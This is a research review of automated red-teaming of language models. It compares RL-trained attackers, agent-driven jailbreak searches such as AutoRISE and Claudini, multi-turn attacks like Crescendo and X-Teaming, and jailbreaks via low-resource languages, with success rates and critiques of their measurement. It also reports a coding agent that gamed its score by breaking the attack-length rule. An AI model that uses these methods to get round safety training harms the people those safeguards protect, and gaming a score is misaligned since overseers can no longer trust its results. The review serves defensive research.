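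### OpenAI's two-part method

OpenAI had tackled this problem at the end of 2024 in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). A language model first produced thousands of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting requests from an existing data set. Each goal came with its own success rule. For the harmless goal of getting a model to recommend daily exercise, for instance, the judge would check whether the reply did so. These rules made it possible to train an attacker for prompt injection, where no general filter can recognise success because the same reply may be right for one user and wrong for another.

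Second, the researchers trained an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. It made five attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. The reward had four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{difference}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

The example term kept the first attempt close to a sample attack written for the same goal, so that different goals would lead to different attacks. The difference term rewarded each later attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. The length term discouraged padding, which can easily make two texts look different. The terms were multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them lowered the product.

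Beutel and colleagues wanted the difference term to compare tactics rather than subjects, so they calculated which directions in the embeddings reflected the goals and removed them. They called what remained the style of the attack. The table gives the results for jailbreaks. Diversity is the average distance between embeddings, and each figure is a mean over three training runs, except for the untrained attacker.

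| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity method | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Own goals and example term, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Several attempts, overall difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, style difference | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker trained with the full method succeeded 17 points less often than the one rewarded for success alone, but its attacks were far more varied. They were still less varied than the untrained attacker's. The full method seems better for a safety team than rewarding success alone, which produced an attacker that had in effect found one attack. The choice between the last three rows is less clear. Success varied between runs by about 13 points under the full method and by 42 under the curiosity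 method.

The success column counts every reply that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, whether or not it met the attacker's goal. Judged by each goal's own rule, the version with one attempt succeeded 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts only 3%. The attacker had mostly learned to set off the filter in any way it could, regardless of the goal it was given. The reward probably contributed to this, because the success term for jailbreaks averaged the filter's score with the score from the goal's own rule. An attacker could therefore earn half the credit while neglecting the rule, which multiplying the scores prevented elsewhere.

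That was not possible for prompt injection, where the goal's own rule was the only measure of success. The researchers trained the attacker on injections planted in web pages and tested it on injections planted in the results of software calls. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and kept most of the variety (0.20 against 0.23). The version limited to one attempt in training succeeded 32% of the time, with a variety score of 0.21, so here the generated goals accounted for most of the improvement and the reward for differing from earlier attempts added little.

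He and colleagues later took the comparison of tactics further by having a language model read each successful injection and describe how it diverts the target from the user's task. The program condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. A judge then rates how fully the list explains each new attack, and successful attacks earn a larger bonus when the list explains them less. A successful attack that only rewords an old one still earns the basic reward, but almost no bonus. The program rebuilds the list regularly because the attacker could otherwise find one new strategy and keep repeating it for the bonus.

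To test coverage, He and colleagues measured how well the strategies each attacker found could explain injections from an unrelated collection. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new attacker reached about 0.60. This measure is better evidence of coverage than distance between texts, but the new attacker was trained on it, and the collection contains only one family of attacks.

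### AutoRISE, a search over programs

A trained attacker still works inside a program that people wrote, which decides what it sees and how many attempts it gets. *AutoRISE*, from Microsoft, makes that program the thing to improve. A coding agent, Claude Code, edits a single file that contains the prompt templates, the mix of techniques and the rules for choosing targets. The agent cannot change the code that scores the results. Each cycle has four steps:

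1. The agent reads the results of the previous cycle, including success rates for each technique and target and the judges' reasons.
2. It writes down a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, and edits the file to test it.
3. The program attacks the targets for five minutes, and three judges score the replies.
4. If the overall score has risen, the edit stays. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version.

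The overall score is

$$S = 0.6\,s + 0.1\,(d+n+c+t)$$

where *s* is the share of attacks that succeed, *d* the average distance between prompts, *n* the share of prompts unlike those of the last three cycles, *c* the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and *t* the share of targets that the program broke at least once. Because this is a sum, the agent can make up for repetitive attacks with a higher success rate, which OpenAI's product was meant to prevent. The attacks did turn out narrow. In a search against four moderately well-defended models, three of the nine starting techniques produced 90% of the successes. In a search against two better-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques almost never worked, and two techniques that the agent added accounted for 97%.

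The best-controlled experiment compares three agents with different amounts of freedom to change an attack program over 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add new techniques as text templates, and the third could rewrite anything in the program. All three had the same starting program, judges and time per cycle. Average success in the later cycles was 46% for the first agent, 64% for the second and 79% for the third. The best single cycles of the second and third agents were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so the freedom to rewrite the program mainly made high success more consistent. Each agent had only one run, against one target.

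### What the 17-point gain compares

Each search also produced a fixed set of 200 prompts, which the researchers tested on 11 models against seven existing data sets and prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo. On the five models that neither search had used, the set from the easier search, AutoRISE-Standard, averaged 40.0%. The strongest rival, the JBDistill-Bench data set, averaged 23.0%, which gives the reported gain of 17.0 points. The table shows how much the gain varies between models. "Best rival" is the highest score of any other set on that model.

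| Model | Best rival | AutoRISE-Standard | AutoRISE-Frontier | Used in a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% | no |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% | no |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% | no |
| Grok 4 | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% | no |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 12.2% | yes (Frontier) |
| o4-mini | 11.0% | 3.0% | 26.8% | yes (Frontier) |

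GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which was one of the targets in AutoRISE-Standard's search. Excluding GPT-4.1-mini reduces AutoRISE-Standard's lead over JBDistill-Bench from 17.0 points to 8.5. AutoRISE-Standard also did worse than the best rival on Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4. AutoRISE-Frontier, which searched against harder targets, gained about 11 points on GPT-5.4 and 16 on o4-mini, but both models were used as targets in its search. On GPT-5.2, which was not, it led by 7 points, though more than 90% of its prompts failed. Its results were very similar across the other four models left out of its search, which suggests that searching against harder targets finds weaknesses that more models share.

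The comparison used the same judges throughout and gave every model the prompts unchanged, but it did not control for the effort put into creating the prompts. AutoRISE spent $116 on its two searches and kept only prompts that had already jailbroken a model, ranked by how harmful the answers were. Several of the older sets consist mostly of undisguised harmful requests. The 17 points therefore show that AutoRISE wrote a harder test than those sets, but they are weak evidence of whether it would beat another search method with the same money and number of queries.

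The same three judge models guided the search and scored the final test, so the agent may have learned to exploit their mistakes. The judges agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, but on older data sets rather than on AutoRISE's own attacks. When retested, AutoRISE-Frontier prompts that had worked once worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the overall success rates barely changed.

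Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested their attackers on models left out of training. The 14-billion-parameter attacker's single-message success rate on HarmBench fell from 79.5% against GPT-4.1 to between 61% and 69% against three other models. The attacker transferred well, but all three were small open-weight models, and AutoRISE's results show that recent closed models can be much harder to attack.

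*Claudini* (2026) is a fairer test of what a coding agent adds. The agent rewrote GCG-style white-box algorithms, and every algorithm had the same computing budget per attack. The researchers also tuned 25 existing methods automatically, with 100 trials each, before the comparison. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection and not used in the search, the agent's best algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned methods. Most of the agent's improvements combined known ideas, and it did far worse when it started without the library of earlier methods.

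In one run, the agent stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game its score. It made the attack string longer than the rules allowed, searched for random starting points that happened to score well, and restarted from its own best earlier answers. These changes greatly improved the training score but did not help on the held-out test.

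## Experiments with attacks spread over a conversation

Most of the attackers described so far put a whole attack into one message. TAP, for instance, learns from the target's refusals, but it sends each new version in a fresh conversation, so the target never sees what it refused before. In a multi-turn attack, the earlier messages and replies stay in view. At turn *t*, the target *M* writes its reply *r* from the whole history as well as the attacker's latest message *q*:

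$$r_t = M(q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, q_t)$$

The judge usually scores only the final reply, so an attack can succeed even if all the earlier replies are harmless. Most of the experiments use English text, and conversations that switch languages or include images may expose other weaknesses.

### What a conversation gives the attacker

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety mechanisms are most reliable when a request is openly harmful and fits in one message. In a conversation, an attacker can begin with ordinary background questions and get the target to accept a framing. The last message can then look innocent on its own, because its meaning depends on the earlier ones.

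A high success rate for a multi-turn attack could come from the context of the conversation, but it could also come from feedback or repeated attempts. Each reply shows the attacker what the target refuses. An attacker allowed five messages also has five chances to succeed, and might do just as well with five unrelated attempts.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model and sorted its messages by how harmful they looked. Successful attacks usually began with safe messages and gradually became riskier. Some failed attacks revealed their purpose too early, while others stayed so mild that they never reached the harmful request. The right pace depended on the target model. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two messages, but attacks on GPT-OSS-20B rarely did, perhaps because the refusal stayed in the conversation history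 and the model kept to it.

### Crescendo, GOAT and X-Teaming

Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan introduced in 2024, is the standard example of gradual escalation. The attacker model works from a fixed instruction with a few examples. It opens with a harmless question on a related subject. Each later message builds on the target's last reply and asks for slightly more.

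GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) gives the attacker a choice of seven known jailbreak techniques. Before each message, the attacker reasons about the target's last reply, the techniques available and what to do next. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* reports that GOAT succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4o within ten attempts. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GOAT one attempt per request against GPT-4.1-mini, and it succeeded on about 30%. The two results may be consistent, since with ten independent attempts at a 30% success rate, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time.

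X-Teaming divides the work among several agents. A planner writes several plans for each harmful request, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and an outline of the conversation. Another agent carries out a plan, and a judge scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, an optimiser rewrites the message. If the plan fails, the system can start again with another plan.

### Five attacks under the same conditions

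These methods each use their own budget, judge and retry rules, so their published success rates are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. Each attack has five parts: a strategy (the overall plan), a prompt generator that writes the messages, a refinement step that rewrites failed ones, a flow control that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop, and a judge.

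| Attack | Strategy | Writes its messages | Changes course according to | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | fixed | during the conversation | refusals | 5-point scale |
| Chain of Attack | fixed | beforehand | similarity to the goal | yes or no |
| ActorBreaker | new for each request | beforehand | refusals | 5-point scale |
| Foot-in-the-Door | fixed | beforehand | refusals | yes or no |
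| X-Teaming | new for each request | during the conversation | the judge's score | 5-point scale |

Chain of Attack plans messages that move steadily closer in meaning to the harmful request, and backtracks when the model's replies stop moving in that direction. ActorBreaker approaches the harmful subject through people or things connected with it. Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless version of the request and makes it more harmful in small steps. All three can revise a planned message if it fails.

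The full budget followed each method's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per message and no restarts. The researchers also rescored the results, counting an attack as successful only if three judges all agreed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

| Attack | Full budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Full budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
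|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With its full budget and its own judge, Chain of Attack succeeded on 129 of the 159 behaviours. The limited budget cut this to 73. Requiring the other judges to agree as well, with the same number of exchanges as in the original test, cut it to 33, so the judges mattered more than the budget for this attack. With both restrictions, it succeeded on 18. Crescendo had the lowest success rate of the five attacks under the original conditions and the second highest under the strictest ones. Against the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, it had the highest rate under the strictest conditions.

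The strict figures probably understate what Chain of Attack can do. It ends a conversation once its own lenient judge reports success, so it doesn't use its remaining messages to seek a reply that would satisfy a stricter judge. X-Teaming and Crescendo used the five-point judge, the strictest of the three, during the attack itself, which gave them an advantage when the same judge helped rescore the results. Requiring three judges to agree also means that a real success isn't counted if one judge wrongly rejects it. A better comparison would use the same strict judge for every attack from the start.

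### Which part of an attack matters most

Zhang and colleagues then replaced parts of Crescendo with parts from the other attacks, one at a time, while keeping the budget and judge fixed. Replacing its prompt generator lowered success substantially. Changing refinement and flow control had less effect. The researchers conclude that prompt generation accounts for most of the variation. They also note that the two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both generate each message in response to the previous reply.

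Elaborate planning seems to matter less. The team ran Crescendo's generator up to 15 times per behaviour with extra randomness, and compared it with X-Teaming's generator, which used a different plan in each run. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within a few runs, and the two finished with about the same rate. X-Teaming's plans made the opening messages slightly more varied, but its whole conversations against Llama 3 70B were no more varied than Crescendo's, with an average similarity between runs of 0.784 for both.

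The smaller parts can still have a large effect. The team built a new attack, CrescendoX, from Crescendo's generator and X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. It beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, while plain Crescendo did better on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. CrescendoX and Crescendo share a generator, so any difference between them comes from the other parts. Success against GPT-5 rose from 25.2% with Crescendo to 38.7% with CrescendoX, and success against Qwen 3.5 Flash rose from 28.3% to 65.4%. The ranking of the parts may therefore depend on the target and on which attack the experiment starts from.

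A good generator doesn't have to read the target's replies either. SEMA trains an attacker to write all of its messages in advance, rewarding scripts that lead the target to a final reply that is harmful, detailed and still about the original request. Feng and colleagues trained the attacker against Llama 3.1 8B and then tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, with one attempt at each HarmBench behaviour. It succeeded on 79.8%, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo, which adapted its messages to GPT-4.1-mini's replies. The result shows that an attacker can learn enough from feedback during training to do without it in the conversation, even against a model it wasn't trained on.

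### Evidence that extra turns help

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the clearest gains from using several messages. The attacker model, Grok-3-mini, rewrites a harmful request, reads the refusal and tries again in the same conversation. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 35% of requests with one message and on 86% with up to five.

But five messages are also five chances. If each message had an independent 35% chance of success, the rate over five would be

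$$1-(1-0.35)^5 = 0.88$$

or 88%, slightly more than AutoAdv achieved. Real requests differ in difficulty, and five separate attempts would probably do worse than that because some requests would resist them all. The conversation may therefore have helped, but the experiment can't show it without a comparison in which the attacker sends five single messages in five new conversations.

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful requests. They trained attacker models to write scripts, tested the scripts on several target models, kept those that worked, and trained the attackers again on the enlarged collection. For comparison, they had another attacker, ADV-LLM, write single-message attacks for the same requests. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of messages. In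 the five categories where single messages did worst, six-message scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

That figure overstates the effect of spreading an attack over several turns. The scripts had already passed a test of success, and a different attacker, ADV-LLM, wrote the single messages. ADV-LLM was developed against a Llama model and transfers poorly to some others. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 68.1% of one set of requests against Qwen2.5-3B and on 6.7% against GPT-4.1-mini. Picking out the categories with the lowest single-message success rates widens the gap further, since some of those rates will have been low by chance. The scripts' success rate is also uncertain because judges disagree. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one judge put it at 83.3% and another at 26.6%.

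*SEMA* includes a cleaner comparison, in which Feng and colleagues trained the same attacker model with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten messages. Success against Qwen2.5-3B rose as the limit increased to seven and fell at ten, possibly because the attacker, with only 3 billion parameters, couldn't write good scripts of that length. This is fairly good evidence that more turns help, because the attacker and the training method stayed the same. But the attacks that worked best also contained the most text, so length may explain part of the gain.

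### Matching a conversation with repeated single attempts

A fair test would give both kinds of attack the same number of messages, and Feng and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this. With one attempt at each HarmBench behaviour against GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA succeeded on 79.8% and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained to write single messages, on 15.1%. SEMA reached 96.8% with five attempts, and Jailbreak-R1 reached 93.5% with 50. Five SEMA scripts would come to 50 messages even if each had ten, the longest limit in the comparison of lengths. SEMA's lead therefore shrinks from about 65 points with one attempt each to about 3 points when both attackers send a similar number of messages.

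The comparison is flawed because the attackers learned in different ways and a rate of 97% leaves little room for another attacker to do better. But it shows that multi-turn attacks can lose much of their advantage when attempts are counted by message. That count would be useful to a developer who limits how many messages a user can send, while the rate per conversation, where the multi-turn attacker is far ahead, would be more useful to one who looks for suspicious conversations.

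In contrast, He et al. found that two multi-turn attacks did much better than a single-message attack against a well-defended target. They compared their trained attacker, TRACE, with methods that had similar or much larger query budgets. The single-message method AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 40.9% across three targets, higher than Crescendo (28.7%) or X-Teaming (38.4%). But against GPT-OSS-20B, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on HarmBench was only 3.8%, while ActorAttack (another name for ActorBreaker) reached 40.9% and TRACE more than 80%. ActorAttack has no special training, so training alone can't explain the gap.

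Even there, a different single message can do much better. FlipAttack, a simple fixed rewrite, succeeded on 29.6% of the same behaviours against GPT-OSS-20B when Feng and colleagues ran it with the HarmBench judge. With a stricter judge, the rate was 3.1%. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier comparison, also found large differences between single-message and multi-turn versions of attacks, but which version did better depended on the model. It ran each prompt only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Conversations seem to help against some targets, but no one has shown a fixed advantage across all of them.

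### Folding a conversation into one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested whether successful multi-turn jailbreaks still work as a single prompt. They took 537 jailbreak conversations by human red-teamers, dropped the target's replies and combined the attacker's messages into one prompt. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), uses three fixed formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list and a piece of code. The table gives the success rates.

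| Target | Original conversation | The three formats, lowest to highest | Best of the three for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2%, 81.4%, 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2%, 62.6%, 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8%, 87.5%, 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2%, 87.3%, 88.6% | 95.5% |

The main reported gain, a rise in success rate from 71.5% to 89.0% on GPT-4o, comes from comparing one run of the conversation with the best of three prompts. With a single format, success rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in six, with an average gain of about 2 points. The share of replies with the maximum harm score fell in ten of the twelve. A folded prompt is therefore about as likely to get a harmful answer as the original conversation, but the answer is usually less complete.

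This still weakens the claim that turns are essential. The attacks mostly worked even though the target gave no intermediate replies that could have led it to comply. Some tactics did depend on real turns, such as telling the model to carry on after a refusal. The main limitation is that every prompt came from a conversation in which people had already attacked a model successfully, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have written the single-prompt version without holding the conversation first.

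### Replaying only the last messages

A study from October 2026 separates the two questions. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful attacks and removed messages from the beginning. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, and the target wrote new replies. If the last *k* messages of an attack score ṽₖ in the replay, and the original scored *v*, the effective horizon is the smallest *k* that does about as well:

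$$H=\min\{k : \tilde v_k \ge v-\epsilon\}$$

Here ε is a small tolerance. The ratio of *H* to the length of the original attack is 1 when the replay needed every message.

In one example, the judge scored the replies to a five-message attack 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. In a new conversation, the last message alone scored 4 and the last two together scored 5, so the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4.

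The main test used X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B. From 1,500 harmful requests, the researchers obtained 111 attacks that succeeded on the fifth message. Their average ratio was 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five. TROJail, a trained attacker, gave similar results against Llama 3.1 8B. For two-message attacks, the average was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. The ratio for such an attack can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough on its own in about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks.

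A study by He and colleagues found something similar by removing one earlier exchange at a time and regenerating the final reply. In successful attacks, 52.9% of removals didn't change the outcome, while the other 47.1% turned a success into a failure. These figures are less precise than they look, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Some exchanges may seem necessary only because the final message happened to fail on the second try. The replay study has a similar weakness, since a short sequence may have worked by chance. Wei and colleagues say that repeated replays would make the estimate more robust.

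### Why an attack can take more turns to find than to repeat

Suppose that only one of ten framings works on a target. An attacker that tries a different one in each message will need 5.5 messages on average to find it. After that, anyone can repeat the attack with one message, because the failed messages were needed only for the search and didn't contribute to the target's final answer.

Successful five-message attacks would have a ratio of 0.2 if all multi-turn attacks were like this, and 1 if every message were needed to build up context. The measured average of 0.51 suggests that context usually matters but that the attack needs only the most recent part of it. In the example with scores of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, the last message depended on the one before, but the first three may only have helped the attacker work out what to ask.

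The effort needed to find an attack limits how many people can discover it, but once it is found, the number who can copy it depends on the effort needed to repeat it. If a developer's filter triggers only after a long suspicious build-up, it will miss a copy that starts near the end of the original conversation.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether early messages should be rewarded during training. TROJail normally rewards every message in a successful attack equally. Reducing the reward for messages before the effective horizon raised success within three attempts by an average of 6.9 points across nine combinations of target and test set. Removing that reward entirely improved only five of the nine, which fits the idea that early messages help the attacker discover later ones. But the results are erratic. Against Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, the success rate was 95.3% with 10% of the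 early reward, 77.5% with 30%, and 85.8% with all of it. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this variation, so the experiment is only weak evidence.

### Success rates against newer models

The same study ran X-Teaming against six models on 159 HarmBench behaviours. Each attack had five turns, with up to five more if it failed. Some of the extended attacks continued from the full conversation, while others went back to the highest-scoring point and kept only the messages needed to reach that score again.

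| Target | After five turns | Continued with full history | Continued with shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |

Newer models vary widely in how vulnerable they are to the same attack. X-Teaming succeeded more than three times as often against Gemini 3.8 Flash as against GPT-5.6 Luna, a difference too large to be due to chance with 159 behaviours. ActorBreaker produced a similar gap between the two models, with success rates of 26.4% and 8.2%.

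The shortened history worked better than the full conversation for every model, with an average gain of 17.4 points compared with 8.8. Going back to the highest-scoring point explains only part of the difference, because attacks that did so but kept all the messages leading up to it gained 10.5 points on average. The shortened version of X-Teaming used an average of 16.3 queries per behaviour, including those spent on finding the shorter history, and the full version used 17.1, so extra queries don't explain the difference either. A longer conversation can therefore make an attack harder, perhaps because the target stays consistent with its earlier refusals.

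The attack success rates after five turns are better read as lower bounds on how vulnerable these models are, because the attacker was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that is much older than most of its targets and was not trained for the task. Turn counts can also understate the number of queries, since X-Teaming can rewrite a message several times before moving to the next turn. When it continued failed attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna with the full history, it used 18.7 queries for an average of 4.8 turns.

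## Experiments across languages

Safety training relies mostly on English examples, so a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Zulu. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of this gap. In one from 2023, researchers translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which are those with little text in models' training data. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

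Another 2023 project produced MultiJail, a test set that later studies also use. It contains 315 harmful prompts, 300 of them from Anthropic's human red-teaming data, which people translated into nine other languages. Prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages. Both projects used prewritten requests, while later work also automated the writing of the attacks.

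### The translation loop of MM-ART

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, describe MM-ART, a system built at Amazon that holds whole conversations in languages its attacker never writes. It works as follows:

1. An attacker model writes an opening message in English, imitating five human examples about one kind of harm.
2. A translation program puts the message into the test language and sends it to the target.
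3. The target replies in that language, and the program translates the reply back into English.
4. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the English version and marks the reply safe or unsafe.
5. The attacker reads the English conversation and writes the next message, which goes through the same steps.

The program keeps two copies of each conversation, one in English for the attacker and judge and one in the test language for the target. The researchers chose this design because the attacker wrote worse messages when they prompted it in languages other than English.

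They ran it for five turns against six targets: four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. Besides the generated openings, they used 117 written by people and 178 from MultiJail. The table gives the average share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

| Language | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% |
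| French | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% |

Singhania and colleagues also give an average of 68.5% for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but that figure covers only Hindi and Japanese. Including Arabic lowers the average to 65.3%.

Japanese probably came out worst because of the choice of target models. Four of the six were Llama models, which don't officially support Japanese, and Japanese averaged 77% on those. On the other two, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all fell between 56% and 64%. A shortage of data can't easily explain the result, since Japanese has plenty of text online.

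The paper claims that models show up to 195% more vulnerabilities outside English. That figure compares five turns in Japanese with a single message in English, and it leaves out the two smallest targets. With five turns in both languages, the increase is about 74% across all six targets. Going from one turn to five multiplied the success rate by 1.7 to 2.0 in every language, so the extra turns helped about as much in English as elsewhere. Extra turns also give the attacker more chances to succeed.

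### Plain translation against later models

The models MM-ART tested all date from 2024. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models, some slightly newer, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski translated MultiJail prompts by machine and kept the 47 with the best translations. These prompts mostly failed when sent as single messages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model was safest in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

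Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a harmful response rate of 83.5% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the MultiJail paper tested its prompts both alone and with an explicit malicious instruction, and Marx and Dunaiski don't say which condition produced the older figure.

Multi-turn conversations gave different results. The researchers took 55 of the human jailbreak conversations that Ha and colleagues had converted into single prompts, translated the attackers' messages and sent them one at a time. These scripts drew harmful replies 72.7% of the time in English, 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Kiswahili, 49.1% in isiZulu and 45.7% in isiXhosa. The rate was highest in English, the reverse of MM-ART's result. But people had written these scripts to work in English, and the scripts stayed fixed even when a translated message went wrong.

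*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested attacks using text and images in US English and Mexican Spanish. Attacks succeeded less often against the newer generation in three out of four model families, but which models were most vulnerable still depended on the language.

### Four manipulations in Minionese

Translation is only one way of moving a request out of English. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared four while trying to keep the meaning constant. They started with 385 harmful English prompts and gave each a harmless twin with the same structure. They then produced versions in 18 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Yoruba and Guaraní:

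- **Translation** puts the whole prompt into the other language.
- **Code-switching**, which means mixing languages, translates only the words that distinguish the harmful prompt from its twin and leaves the rest in English.
- **Transliteration** translates the prompt and then spells it in a different alphabet.
- **Translationese** translates the prompt, translates it back into English, and translates it again, so that it picks up the unnatural phrasing of machine translation.

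The targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. On Llama, plain translation succeeded about 8% of the time across five high-resource languages and nearly 80% of the time across the five with the least data. Repeated translation worked better than a single pass in some languages, raising the success rate on Aya in Korean from 14% to 51%. The success rate of code-switching varied less between languages than that of plain translation.

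Attacks transliterated into Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time on Llama in Korean and Hindi, but 0% of the time on Qwen in Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so transliteration should barely have changed the text. Their plain translations had succeeded 75% and 90% of the time, so the drop to 0% looks more like a fault in the conversion or the scoring than a property of the model.

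Ifebi and colleagues count any coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a success, which makes the highest figures hard to interpret. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed how much the scoring method can matter. They translated 50 requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guaraní, sent them to three small models, and took the best result for each request. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another model graded whether the replies were specific and convincing answers. The researchers reviewed 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

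Minionese uses a judge that is better than a list of refusal phrases, and it removes replies that are very short or in the wrong language. A fluent reply that doesn't address the request would still pass both checks. The 97% success rate for Zulu on Llama therefore shows that the model hardly ever refused, but not how often it gave harmful help.

### Why refusal fails

Ifebi and colleagues also looked inside the three models to see where refusal breaks down. A model turns a prompt *x* into a long list of numbers, *h*(*x*), at each of its layers. Earlier research found a direction in these numbers along which refused prompts differ from answered ones. If *r* is that direction, the model refuses when

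$$r\cdot h(x) > \tau$$

where τ is a threshold. On this account, a harmful request can get through in two ways.

In the first case, the model doesn't recognise the harm. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell harmful prompts from matched harmless ones. In the later layers, it did little better than chance for Yoruba and Zulu.

In the second case, the model detects the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. The classifier worked well for Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, even where the target model often complied. The information was present, but in a different direction from its English equivalent, at an angle of 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and 85 to 90 degrees for those with the least data.

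Suppose the English harm signal points exactly along *r*. A signal of equal strength at 50 degrees to *r* contributes 64% as much towards the threshold (cos 50°). At 87 degrees it contributes 5%, so almost none of the signal reaches the refusal mechanism, even though the mechanism is intact in both cases.

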